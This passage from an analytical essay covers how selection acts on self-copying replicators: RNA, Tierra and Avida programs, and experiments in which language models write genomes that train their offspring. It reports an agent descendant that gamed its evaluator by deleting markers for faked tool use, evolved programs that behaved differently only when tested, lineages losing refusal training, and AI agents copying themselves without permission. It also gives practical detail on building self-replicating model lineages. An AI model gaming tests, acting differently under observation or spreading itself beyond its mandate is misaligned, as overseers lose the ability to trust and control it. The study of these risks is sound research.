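A consistent direction of change is not evidence of selection either. The full Price equation adds to the covariance a second term, which measures how offspring differ on average from their own parents. If a hundred models with restrictive licenses each had one child, and 15 of the children had an open license, open licenses would become more common even though every model had reproduced equally. Laufer and colleagues plausibly attribute the trends to pressures from the market and from developers' habits,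 but those pressures may work mainly by influencing what developers change when they make a new model. Evidence of selection would come from comparing how many descendants models with different licenses leave.

Most of the families also span few generations. The study's counts imply that about 21% of fine-tuned models came from a parent that was itself fine-tuned, and only 6% had a recorded great-grandparent. A few lineages reached nearly 40 generations when the researchers included other kinds of derivation. Yudkowsky estimates that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, so small advantages have had little time to accumulate on Hugging Face. Large ones need far less time. Variant C, for example, went from half the population to 98% in ten rounds.

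### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed change

Deliberate changes can also alter how fast a population adapts. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways in which a population can adapt:

- In *Darwinian* evolution, each lineage keeps its inherited behavior, and the population changes only because some lineages grow faster than others.
- In *Lamarckian* evolution, individuals also learn during their lives and pass on what they learned. The name comes from the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals did this.
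- In *agent-directed* evolution, an agent also generates modified versions of itself, has an evaluator compare them, and keeps the best one for further learning.

Copying a model after further training is Lamarckian inheritance. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to agent-directed evolution. *Instrumental succession* (2026) also compares a language model's initial training to Lamarckian inheritance, because the model picks up people's habits of speech. The comparison is loose, since these habits come from people rather than from a parent model.

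Learning can influence selection even when offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. In the *Baldwin effect*, selection favors individuals that learn a useful behavior more easily. Something similar could happen if developers preferred base models that were easy to fine-tune. Such models would then become more common, even if no developer passed on a fine-tuned version.

In Lo and Zhao's model, every individual chooses one of two actions, and in each generation only one action allows its users to reproduce. A lineage grows fastest over time if the share of its members choosing each action equals the probability that the action succeeds. If all of them chose the action more likely to succeed, the lineage would die out the first time that action failed.

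The researchers then changed the first action's probability of success from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already behaved in the way that was now best, while the rest followed the old pattern. With Lamarckian learning, the old lineage closed 10% of its remaining gap in each generation. With agent-directed search, the old lineage first tried one or more variants, each closing a random share of the gap, up to half. The table gives the average number of generations the population took to recover most of the growth it was losing through outdated behavior.

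| Share of the lost growth remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. Making it ten times rarer adds about 28 generations. If no one in the population has the right behavior at the start, it never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation. Learning and search avoid this delay, partly because this version of the model assumes they always move behavior in the right direction.

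### Does directed change weaken selection for copying?

As the old lineage learns, it catches up with its rival, and the difference in growth that drives selection disappears. If learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, the population needs 223 generations to eliminate 99% of its lost growth, compared with 145 without learning. Learning this slow does little for the old lineage at first, but it stops the better lineage from taking over. In a typical run, the better lineage would grow from 0.01% of the population to only about 0.6%.

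If one family of agents finds a better way to copy itself and all the others soon learn it, the first family may never become dominant. The method would still spread, and faster than it could have through selection. Learning therefore weakens the prediction that one family will take over, but not the prediction that copying ability will become common.

Developers can also direct change away from copying. Suppose that retraining turns 20% of C's offspring into Ds in every round. Each C then leaves 2.4 Cs and 0.6 Ds, while each D still leaves two Ds. C's share settles at 40% instead of approaching 100%. If retraining converts a third or more of C's offspring, C's share shrinks toward zero, even though each C still makes three copies and each D makes only two. This is the strongest argument that directed change protects people, and it depends on developers retraining enough of the offspring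 in every generation.

In other circumstances, directed change would speed up the evolution of copying. An agent that edits its own code can test each version and discard the broken ones, so the fact that random errors usually ruin a designed machine gives little reason to think copying won't improve. The agent can also combine several changes that are useless separately, which random mutation would rarely produce together. If the goal of this search rewards spreading, even indirectly, the search can produce better copying before selection has any effect.

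Selection may continue even when the search has a different goal. Lo and Zhao consider an evaluator that guides the old lineage toward the wrong behavior. Trying more variants only gets that lineage to the wrong behavior sooner. The lineage with the right behavior keeps growing faster and eventually takes over, though this can take a very long time. If the evaluator's target in their example were 55% instead of 60%, the better lineage would grow only about 0.5% faster per generation and would need roughly 1,800 generations to go from one in 10,000 to half the population.

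By analogy, developers could train most agents to be helpful while a lineage they left unchanged, which was better at copying itself, slowly outgrew them. But Lo and Zhao assume that nobody retrains the faster-growing lineage. If developers trained it toward the same goal as the others, the difference would disappear and selection could no longer favor one lineage over another. Growth in their model also corresponds to an AI system's performance, so the model applies to copying only where better performance means more working descendants.

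Much therefore depends on what the evaluator measures. Lo and Zhao report that one descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that testers used to detect faked tool use, without fixing the problem. A score based on the number of installations or how long an agent stays running could likewise reward self-copying, even if the people who chose the score only wanted a popular and reliable product.

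## What fast copying costs self-copying programs and molecules

Some experiments select self-copying programs or molecules for little or nothing besides copying. Because nobody favors accurate programs over inaccurate ones, these experiments isolate the effects of selection for copying more cleanly than a market does. Fast copiers often win, but they tend to lose abilities they don't need in their surroundings, and under some conditions slower copiers beat them.

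### RNA in a test tube

Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, stores its genes in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. An enzyme called a replicase copies the RNA. In nature, the RNA has to carry instructions for part of that enzyme and for the virus's protein coat. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) removed this requirement by putting the RNA in a test tube with purified replicase and the raw materials for new RNA. They asked what would happen if the molecules only had to multiply as fast as possible.

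The researchers at first let the reaction run for 20 minutes, then moved 0.02 milliliters of the mixture into a fresh 0.25-milliliter reaction. They made 74 such transfers, each moving 8% of the molecules, so a type of RNA had to multiply 12.5-fold between transfers to keep up its numbers. They gradually shortened the interval to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5 minutes, so that the molecules the enzyme finished first would keep their advantage.

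The enzyme finishes short molecules sooner, and by the 74th transfer the RNA had lost 83% of its length. New RNA now accumulated 2.6 times as fast by weight, which meant about 15 times as many new molecules per minute because each one was so much shorter. Shortness alone would explain only a sixfold gain, and Mills and colleagues suggest that the RNA had also come to interact more efficiently with the enzyme. Random shortening would not have produced this RNA, because the enzyme cannot finish copying random fragments of Qβ RNA.

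The RNA also lost the ability to produce infectious virus after the fourth transfer, when the interval was still 20 minutes. The fastest copier in the tube would therefore have died out on its own in a bacterium. It had high fitness only because the researchers kept supplying the enzyme.

In later experiments, the RNA had to supply the enzyme that copied it. In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, a "host" RNA carried the gene for the essential part of this enzyme, the replicase, and a mixture of bacterial components used the gene to build it. Parasitic RNAs without an intact gene appeared spontaneously and used the hosts' enzyme. According to *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, these parasites arise when an RNA loses part of the gene but keeps the ends that the enzyme recognizes.

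Losing the gene helps a parasite only while hosts are nearby. The hosts could keep replicating alongside parasites when the researchers enclosed the RNA in tiny water droplets suspended in oil. A parasite can use only the enzyme in its own droplet, so it cannot exploit the whole population at once.

### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Tom Ray found that programs could also evolve to reproduce by using other programs' copying code. He built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and processor time. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), he started with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, in a memory that held about 60,000 instructions. Every new copy received a share of processor time. Once the memory was 80% full, the system began deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that had made the most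 errors. It also flipped bits at random, in memory and during copying, so some offspring differed from their parents.

A program in Tierra could not overwrite another program's memory, but it could run the code there. Programs located their own parts by searching for short marker patterns. A single flipped bit could turn the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The altered program then measured its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring of that length, which had no copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but their search for the routine could lead them to one in a neighboring program, which they could run to copy themselves. Parasites like this usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

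When conditions favored short programs, these parasites did better than the original program as long as hosts were common. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a copying routine to reproduce. Their failed searches counted as errors, which hastened their deletion, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, as predators and prey often do. A parasite's fitness depended on which other programs were present.

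Hosts then evolved resistance, and parasites evolved ways past it. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, describes the main types:

| Length in instructions | How the program reproduces |
|---|---|
| 80 (the original) | Copies itself with its own code |
| 45 | Runs the copying routine of a nearby program |
| 79 | Copies itself and resists the 45-instruction parasite |
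| 51 | Lives off others, including the resistant hosts |
| 80 (19 instructions changed) | Copies itself and makes parasites' processors copy it too |
| 61 | Copies itself only when next to similar programs |
| 27 | Captures control as cooperating programs pass it to each other |

Ray tested the resistance by placing one 45-instruction parasite between two 79-instruction hosts. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out. The altered 80-instruction program had a more aggressive defense. When a parasite ran this host's copying routine, the routine replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with the host's, and from then on the processor copied the host. Programs of this kind drove the parasites to extinction.

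Selection also made self-copying programs much more efficient. The original program needed 839 processor steps for its first copy, while the shortest self-copier that evolved had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps. Other runs with the same settings got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, so chance determined how close each population came to the best known solution.

Besides shortening their code, programs could copy themselves faster by improving the copying loop. In one long run, a program evolved a loop that copied three instructions on each pass instead of one, so it spent less time checking whether it had finished. Human programmers use the same technique. The new loop took six processor steps per instruction copied, compared with ten for the original. It was more complex than the original loop, although the whole program had shrunk to 36 instructions.

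Whether selection favored short programs depended on how Ray chose to allocate processor time. If every program received the same amount per turn, short ones had the advantage. When time was proportional to length, populations stayed near 80 instructions for long periods and then jumped to between 400 and 800. When longer programs received more than a proportional share, one population evolved programs of over 23,000 instructions. Selection for fast copying therefore favors small replicators only when extra length slows copying.

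Parasites could also prevent the best competitors from taking over. Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths together, turned off mutation, and let them compete for 30 million instructions. Only the eight shortest types survived. When Ray added the 45-instruction parasite to the same mixture, 16 types remained, including the parasite. A prediction based only on the hosts' copying speeds would have overestimated the number of extinctions.

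### Slower programs that tolerate mutation

A fast copier can also lose to a slower one with greater *mutational robustness*, the ability to keep working after a mutation. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain why with two programs, A and B. Suppose half of all copies carry a mutation, and 10% of A's mutated copies still work, compared with 20% of B's. Overall, 55% of A's copies work and 60% of B's do. If both copy at the same speed, B grows about 9% faster, so B still wins if A copies only slightly faster. If A copies 1.5 times as fast, A easily wins.

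But suppose every copy carries a mutation, and only 10% of A's copies work, compared with 20% of B's. Although A copies faster, B leaves four working copies for every three of A's. With these numbers, B overtakes A once about 91% of copies carry a mutation. Selection favors the variant with the higher copying speed multiplied by the share of copies that work, provided the descendants inherit both.

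Claus Wilke and colleagues tested this in Avida, another system of self-copying programs that compete for processor time. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), they bred two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, they compared the most common program in each population with its counterpart. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that had evolved at the lower mutation rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast. In two of these pairs, according to Wilke and Adami, it was more than ten times as fast.

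The researchers then made the programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at various mutation rates. The faster program won every time at low rates, and the slower one won every time at high rates. This shows that robustness can overcome even a very large speed advantage, but not how often it does, because the researchers picked the pairs with the largest differences in speed.

They called this "survival of the flattest". The name comes from picturing a landscape where similar programs lie close together and faster copiers stand higher. The fast program is on a tall, narrow peak, so most mutations make its offspring copy much more slowly. Many of the slow program's mutated offspring copy almost as well as their parent because its peak, though lower, is broader. In Caltech's announcement of the experiment, Wilke said that organisms can trade speed for robustness, and that the best combination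 of the two wins.

The mutation rates were high. In one pair, the slower program began to win at about 1.25 mutations per copy. When people copy an AI model's weights as a file, errors are so rare that robustness to mutation gives almost no advantage. It could matter much more for language-model replicators that rewrite their own instructions each time they reproduce, since many of their offspring might not work.

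Evidence from living things came later. RNA viruses mutate quickly enough to make the effect plausible, but in 2003 Wilke and Adami knew of no clear demonstration. In one frequently cited experiment, a strain of vesicular stomatitis virus took over when it started as a tenth of the population but not when it started as a thousandth. A faster-copying strain might have failed because its rivals were more robust, because it was unlucky, or because it was at a disadvantage while rare. *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013) reports that researchers had since confirmed the effect in biochemical systems.

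Virologists usually measure a variant's fitness by how fast it replicates, but *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses* warns that measuring individual variants may give a misleading picture of the population they belong to. An AI developer who measured only how fast one agent copies itself might be misled in the same way.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra started with a self-copying program that Ray had written. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with random bytes. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 bytes each and treated every string as a program in a language with ten instructions. In each round, the system joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran the combined code, and split the result back into two programs. A running program could change itself or its partner. Nothing in the system rewarded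 any particular behavior.

Self-copying programs nevertheless took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Once a program can write itself over its partner, each copy it makes can do the same. But when the researchers added one hand-written self-copier to a random soup, its kind took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time. In its first pairing, the self-copier had an even chance of being placed second, in which case its partner's code ran first and might destroy it.

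SUBLEQ is a language with only one instruction, and the shortest self-copier the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes. They then designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte self-copier. Neither language produced a self-copier spontaneously, even after billions of executions. But when the researchers inserted one by hand, its descendants often took over quickly. A setting can therefore be very unlikely to produce a replicator and still allow one to spread.

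Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another, not because of random mutation. Their evidence was that takeovers by self-copiers were about as common without mutation. But they could detect a self-copier only indirectly, after it had taken over the soup.

Two of the same researchers later helped revise this explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, detected self-copiers directly with a program that runs a candidate beside random data for five generations and checks how much of the candidate survives. In a soup of interacting programs, they tested about 5 million programs on average before finding the first self-copier. When they instead generated programs by drawing every byte at random, they needed 29 million. That number fell to 450,000 when they made each byte equally likely to be an instruction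 or a meaningless filler.

Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find self-copiers, although the faster method relied on people choosing how often instructions appeared. Self-copiers still need interaction to spread, since a program that never meets another has nothing to copy itself onto. Knierim and colleagues also blocked programs from combining copied pieces into more complex ones. Self-copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over.

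### When solving a task pays

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added a reward for useful work. They began with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, written in the machine code of the Z80, a real 8-bit processor. They divided the programs among 32 areas and assigned each area a different polynomial to calculate. If a program gave the right answer for three test inputs, its chance of interacting with another program rose from 30% to as much as 100%, minus a deduction for the time it took. A program that passed the test still needed its own copying code to reproduce.

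The earliest successful self-copiers were long chains of instructions in which each pair copied two bytes. They filled all 32 bytes and left no room for calculation, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Programs that copied a whole block of memory with a single Z80 instruction later took over. These needed only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks rose once they had spread.

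The compact copiers also took over when solving tasks earned no reward, though more slowly. Their other advantage was that they were the most likely of the self-copiers to keep copying correctly after the researchers changed one, four or eight of their bytes.

The reward for arithmetic mattered more when the researchers removed the block-copying instruction and its close relatives. Programs then evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. These programs consistently replaced the long chains when arithmetic was rewarded, but without the reward the replacement was still incomplete after ten million rounds. The reward changed how programs reproduced because the more compact copying method left room for the arithmetic.

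Reward alone did not produce solutions to the harder tasks. A population of 524,288 programs that all had the same task made little progress on anything but the simplest polynomials, even with partial credit for close answers. Populations did much better when split among the 32 tasks, with about 5% of interactions able to pair programs from different areas. Solutions to easy tasks could then spread and become starting points for harder ones.

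The programs also solved more of the harder tasks in a comparison where the system copied them automatically and exactly. They could use all 32 bytes for calculation and had no copying code for a mutation to break. As in the earlier example of tax software, self-copying is a disadvantage when something else already makes the copies.

The test's deduction for running time led many programs to evolve to stop as soon as they had the answer. A minority stopped early only during tests, relying on a processor value that was always zero when programs interacted but nonzero in 15 of every 16 possible test inputs. Selection can therefore produce programs that behave differently when tested, without any intention to deceive. These programs were doing what each situation favored, not hiding a fault, since reproduction carried no penalty for long running times.

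### What carries over to AI systems

The shortened RNA and the Tierra parasites lost functions that their surroundings supplied. An AI agent could similarly spread by using other agents' installation tools instead of having its own. It could then be smaller and need less compute than a self-sufficient agent, but it would stop spreading if it lost access to those tools. How far a lineage can spread therefore depends on what it needs from its surroundings, as well as on how fast it copies itself.

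The pressure to become smaller may be weaker for AI. A small model is faster to copy and cheaper to run, but customers may choose a larger one because it works better, much as one of Ray's time-sharing rules gave larger programs an advantage. The compressed copies of IBM's Granite model partly resemble Spiegelman's shortened RNA, but people made those copies.

Size also limits the comparison. A model with a billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is about 60 million times as large as one of the Z80 programs. Random changes to a few bytes can turn a 32-byte program into a different kind of replicator, but there is no reason to expect them to give a language model a new way of copying itself. New copying methods in AI would more likely come from engineers or from agents that edit code.

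Ray doubted that programs in ordinary machine code could evolve much, because almost any random change breaks them. He therefore gave Tierra a special language with only 32 instructions, in which programs found code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses. The Z80 experiments show that a real processor's instructions can support some evolution. But they ran on an emulator that redirected every out-of-range memory address to a valid one, so an instruction could not crash the program by reaching outside its memory.

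These experiments also guaranteed replicators what they needed to copy themselves. Tierra gave every new program a processor, and Mills and colleagues provided fresh enzyme at every transfer. An AI agent that copies itself without permission is not guaranteed the computing resources to run its copies.

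## Experiments with language models that reproduce and evolve

The self-copying programs in Tierra and Avida were short lists of instructions, far simpler than a language model. In November 2026, Arend Hintze, an artificial-life researcher at Dalarna University in Sweden, wrote *Self-Replicating Language Models*, the most direct test of whether language models can evolve by reproducing. Hintze tried three methods of reproduction. A model could produce a text that trains its offspring, copy its own weights with small changes, or teach a new model from its own output.

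Earlier experiments used *neural network quines*, networks that learn to output their own weights. *Neural Network Quine* (2018) describes one that also learned to classify handwritten digits. It classified 90.4% correctly, compared with 96.3% for an identical network that did not have to reproduce its weights, and it became worse at reproducing them as it specialized in digits. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) objects that such a network still depends on outside machinery to train and copy it. Its networks instead used their own output as input while replicating, and under selection they came to need less training for a given task.

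### A text that trains its own offspring

A language model normally cannot read its own weights. Hintze got around this with an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who proposed that a self-reproducing machine should carry a description of itself and use it twice, as building instructions and as something to copy. In Hintze's main experiments the description is a text called the genome. One generation works as follows:

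1. Software outside the model gives it the prompt "Let there be life!", and the model responds with a text, one byte at a time.
2. The software runs this text as a Python program, which writes a second program, the trainer.
3. The trainer builds a new model and trains it to respond to the same prompt with the same text.
4. The software prompts the new model, and the cycle repeats.

The model samples each byte from the probabilities it has learned, so it sometimes emits a wrong one. These sampling errors are the mutations. The next model trains on the text that contains the wrong byte and learns the error. Models that have memorized their text more thoroughly make fewer errors, so a change to the trainer can change the mutation rate.

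Hintze calls the outside software "the box". The box treats every model alike and never inspects a genome. In a genetic algorithm, by contrast, an outside program makes and alters the copies. The box also blocks access to other models' files, so a model cannot reproduce by copying its parent's weights. Hintze compares the box to the cell that provides the machinery to copy a virus, though these models, like the programs in Tierra, never had to find a computer that would run them.

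The first genome was 1,791 bytes long and trained a model with about 1.2 million weights. In three successive generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. All the others failed, because almost every byte was working code. One error changed the name under which the trainer saved the new model, so the box could not find it.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this genome while working as Hintze's coding agent. To see whether other models could do the same, Hintze gave them a description of the box and asked for a genome. Five of nine flagship models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, wrote one that produced working grandchildren. Of the other four, one was unavailable, and a content filter blocked the request to Opus 5.5. Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights also succeeded, but none of the 18 compressed models that Hintze ran locally did. The flagship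 and open-weight models each had one conversation with up to five attempts, so a failure does not show that a model lacks the ability.

### Two rules for choosing parents

Hintze started a population with a deliberately poor copier to see whether selection could improve copying. This copier had a model with about 27,000 weights, and only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its text included 48 extra lines that set the model's size and training details. Python ignored these lines, so a mutation in one could change how well the model learned without crashing the program.

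Each of the 100 models received 40 TFLOP of computing per generation, where one TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations. Training a model used part of this budget, and each offspring used one TFLOP of what was left. A model that used 15.6 TFLOP for training could therefore leave 24 offspring. The box then drew the next 100 models at random from all the offspring, including any that would not work.

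Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. The population nearly failed in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of its 100 models worked. Two mutations explain the improvement, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited them. Each mutation deleted a line break, which merged two settings into one unreadable line and disabled both settings.

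| Variant | Training cost (TFLOP) | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| After the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| After the second mutation | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation slowed reproduction and reduced the number of offspring. It still spread through the whole population because six times as many of the offspring were exact copies.

In an earlier experiment with the same ancestor, Hintze drew the 100 parents of each generation in proportion to their copying speed, defined as one divided by the amount of training they took. By generation 17, a mutation had destroyed one model's settings, so its trainer barely trained it. This gave the mutant a very high copying speed, and it was chosen for 99 of the 100 parent slots. But it had not learned its own text, so its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

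Hintze concludes that replication speed is not fitness, but the two rules also differ in how much they favor variants that need few resources to train. Under the fixed budget, a mutant that needed almost no resources to train would leave 39 offspring, compared with 24 for the ancestor. One such mutant among 99 ancestors would fill fewer than two of the next 100 places on average, and its lineage would end there. The speed rule set no such limit on a mutant's advantage, so a mutant that needed one ten-thousandth of the resources of each of 99 rivals would get about 99% of the draws.

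The extinction therefore depended on a rule that let one variant fill nearly every place before anyone knew whether its offspring worked. A company could make the same mistake by giving most of its servers to whichever agent started new instances fastest. No one would allocate places to an AI system spreading without permission, so a sterile variant would be more likely to disappear while its working relatives survived. Hintze reports only one population under each rule, so the experiments do not show how often either outcome would occur.

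### Selected functions improve while others decay

Selection in these populations acted only on copying. Hintze followed three single lineages for longer to see what happens to everything else a genome carries. In two of them, each step compared two offspring of the current model and continued with the better one, even if it was worse than its parent. The score was the square of the share of a model's offspring that worked, divided by the computing needed to copy the model. Squaring the share makes the score proportional to the number of working grandchildren per unit of computing.

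The first lineage carried an abridged short story by Ambrose Bierce, in which a chess-playing machine kills its inventor. The computation needed to make a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 TFLOP to 0.0026. The model lost its attention layer, the part that lets a language model relate one piece of text to another. It could still output its genome, because that only requires a table of which byte belongs in which position. Like the RNA that Mills and colleagues copied in test tubes, it became a better copier by losing an ability that copying did not require. The story also lost its title and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, so every later copy took less computation.

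The second lineage carried 100 questions with their answers, and its first model answered all of them correctly. Neither the answers nor the wording of the questions affected selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. No mutation in this lineage improved its copying, so selection on copying does not guarantee progress even over hundreds of steps.

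Selection in the third lineage depended entirely on how well a simulated agent caught small falling blocks and avoided large ones, using four sensors with a gap in the middle. The agent's controller was a line of 64 letters in the genome, each giving its response to one combination of sensor readings and memory. Because of the gap, a controller that does not use its memory can get at most 77.5% of the trials right. The lineage started at 47.5%, passed that limit within eight steps, and reached a perfect score at step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics processor.

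This speed depended on a *self-mutator* that Hintze had put into the genome. A model that has memorized its text rarely changes it, so the trainer showed each new model several versions of the controller, with about one letter in 16 replaced at random. The model learned to vary about four letters in each offspring and copy the rest faithfully. On average, 16 of 20 offspring were identical to their parent outside the controller. The lineage improved about as fast as the same search run on the controller alone, without a language model, so the model's understanding of language did not help solve the task.

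Even the copying machinery decayed when nothing selected for its efficiency. At step 2 of this lineage, a mutation doubled the compute needed to make most copies, from 11.5 to 23.1 TFLOP. At step 97, the self-mutator damaged itself and could no longer write three of the controller's 12 possible letters.

If larger models decayed in the same way, a lineage selected only for spreading could gradually lose its training to refuse harmful requests, even if refusing didn't slow its spread. This risk would apply to models that retrain their offspring imperfectly, but not to exact copies of a weights file, which would keep the training.

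### When the weights are inherited

Training every offspring from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Hintze next let the models pass on their weights. The text a model produced was now a program that copied the parent's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result. Only changes to the weights were heritable. A sampling error in the program could spoil one act of copying, but the child would generate a new program from its own weights.

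Hintze reused the block-catching task and multiplied a model's expected number of offspring by 1.2 for each additional trial it handled correctly. The ancestor had 10,761 weights and handled half of the 80 trials correctly. Hintze evolved 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations.

| Chance that a weight changes | Average changes per copy | Average accuracy at the end | Best population |
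|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in a million | 1.1 | 57% | 65% |
| 30 in a million | 0.32 | 59% | 73% |
| 10 in a million | 0.11 | 60% | 77% |
| 3 in a million | 0.03 | 57% | 68% |

Most of the improvement came early, and progress then stalled. The code for copying took up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 bytes, so a change in the weights that altered the text usually damaged that code. Such damage accumulated faster than selection could remove it. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, typically after about 1,300 generations.

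Another 12 populations at that rate stopped mutating. In all 12, nearly every working model came to write the same two characters in the line that altered the weights, which turned the rest of the line into a comment that Python skipped. From then on, every child had exactly its parent's weights. Such a variant can take over because mutation never breaks its children. If mutation ruined 10% of a rival's offspring in each generation, the nonmutating variant would grow 11% faster and gain a nearly 200-fold advantage in 50 generations.

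Hintze then tried to prevent this by giving a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent. All 80 populations under this rule died out, either because damage accumulated or because too few children differed from their parents.

*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) reported a precedent in Avida. Populations adapted best over about 15,000 generations with roughly 4.6 mutations per copy. But when a strain with this rate competed against an otherwise identical strain that never mutated, the nonmutating strain eliminated it in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations. The nonmutating strain avoided the immediate harm of bad mutations, and the other strain died out before it could benefit from good ones.

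Clune and colleagues found, however, that populations evolved nearly the best mutation rate in simpler environments where improvements were easy to reach. The rate fell far below the best one only when a lineage had to pass through several worse versions before reaching a better one. A self-copying AI system that could often find useful changes might therefore keep changing.

Hintze argues that Darwinian evolution in weight-copying models may limit itself, because a model, unlike an organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero. A variant that stopped mutating would have limited ability to adapt further, but it could keep multiplying, and if it already spread well, people would be little safer from it. The experiments also used models whose weights encoded both the copying program and the task. An AI agent can instead copy its weights with an ordinary file command, which a change to the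 weights would not alter, although the agent would still have to know when and how to use it. Hintze leaves open whether someone could design a replicator that avoids the conflict.

### Teaching a larger model

To test whether a real language model could reproduce by training its offspring, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights. Its developers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, far too much text for a genome to contain, so the child had to learn from its parent. The genome contained instructions to sample a large amount of text from the parent, then train a new model with random weights to match the parent's probabilities for each next token. The child was also trained to output the genome. Qwen3-0.6B was too small to write such a genome without help, so Hintze fine-tuned it to output one.

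The child inherited the genome much more reliably than the parent's knowledge. After training on about 2 billion tokens, it produced working genomes in 13 of 16 attempts, and 11 of these were exact copies. But it answered only 28 of 100 factual questions correctly, while the parent answered 79. It passed 39% of its attempts at easy programming tasks and none at hard ones, while the parent passed 81% and 34%. On seven standard tests, the child recovered 36% of the parent's advantage over random guessing. The curve that best fits these test scores levels off at about 41%, but a straight line fits as well, so it is not yet clear whether longer training would close the gap.

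The experiment also did not establish a lineage that could continue. A genome from a child trained on 800 million tokens could train a grandchild, but the grandchild was trained on only 100 million tokens and had no working offspring. A first-generation child with that little training had none either, so the grandchild probably failed because it had too little training rather than because it was a generation later.

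Making the 2-billion-token child took about two days on a rented H200 processor, at a cost of $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days and retain about two thirds of its parent's knowledge. This roughly matches the projection for the factual questions but is higher than the curve for the standard tests. Making 100 such children would take one consumer card about four and a half years. A company with thousands of processors could make them far sooner, so the estimate mainly applies to hobbyists and escaped models with few resources.

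Later generations would probably lose still more. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares training on a parent's output to genetic drift, the random loss of rare variants in a small population. Each generation learns from a limited sample of the last one's output, so a fact missing from that sample is lost. In one test, a network learned to draw 30 kinds of handwritten digit, and each new network learned only from its predecessor's drawings. After 15 generations, the networks drew only one kind.

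Adding real examples to the training data can slow or stop this loss. In Gilestro's mathematical model, about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of the original diversity survives when *m* real examples are added in each generation and make up a minority of the training data. One example preserves about 67% and ten preserve 95%, however much other data the child learns from. Preserving rare knowledge takes many more, because a fact that appears in one example in 10,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing among 10,000 real examples. Hintze's children had no real text to learn from, but a model with internet access could collect some. Its offspring might then keep more than these results suggest, though training them would still be expensive.

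### Copying and fine-tuning

Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not currently on a path to Darwinian evolution, because teaching takes substantial resources and loses knowledge, while copying weights favors exact copies. The smallest model that wrote a working genome had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. Hintze is more worried about tiny models, which anyone can rebuild with few resources in every generation, and thinks that selecting a small replicator to exploit a security weakness is feasible. The block-catching lineage makes this plausible for a narrow task that a computer can score quickly, but none of these experiments selected for the ability to exploit security weaknesses.

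Hintze describes, but did not test, a method that would avoid both problems. A model would copy its weights exactly, then fine-tune the copy on a collection of examples that the model had inherited and altered. The copy would start with everything its parent had learned, and each generation would require one fine-tuning run. Variation would come from adding, removing or rewriting examples, which need not damage the program that does the copying. Hintze calls this Lamarckian self-modification rather than Darwinian evolution. But Godfrey-Smith's conditions do not require random mutation, so under them selection could still act on these models if some collections of examples led to more working descendants.

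Parts of this method already work, and skills that a parent model acquires can accumulate in its descendants. Gilestro followed three lineages of a model with 1.5 billion weights through six generations. Each child inherited its parent's adapter and trained it further on 300 examples of a new skill and 150 examples of skills its ancestors had learned. Without merging between lineages, the models ended with an average accuracy of about 80% across all six skills, and accuracy on the first skill rose from 85% to 88%.

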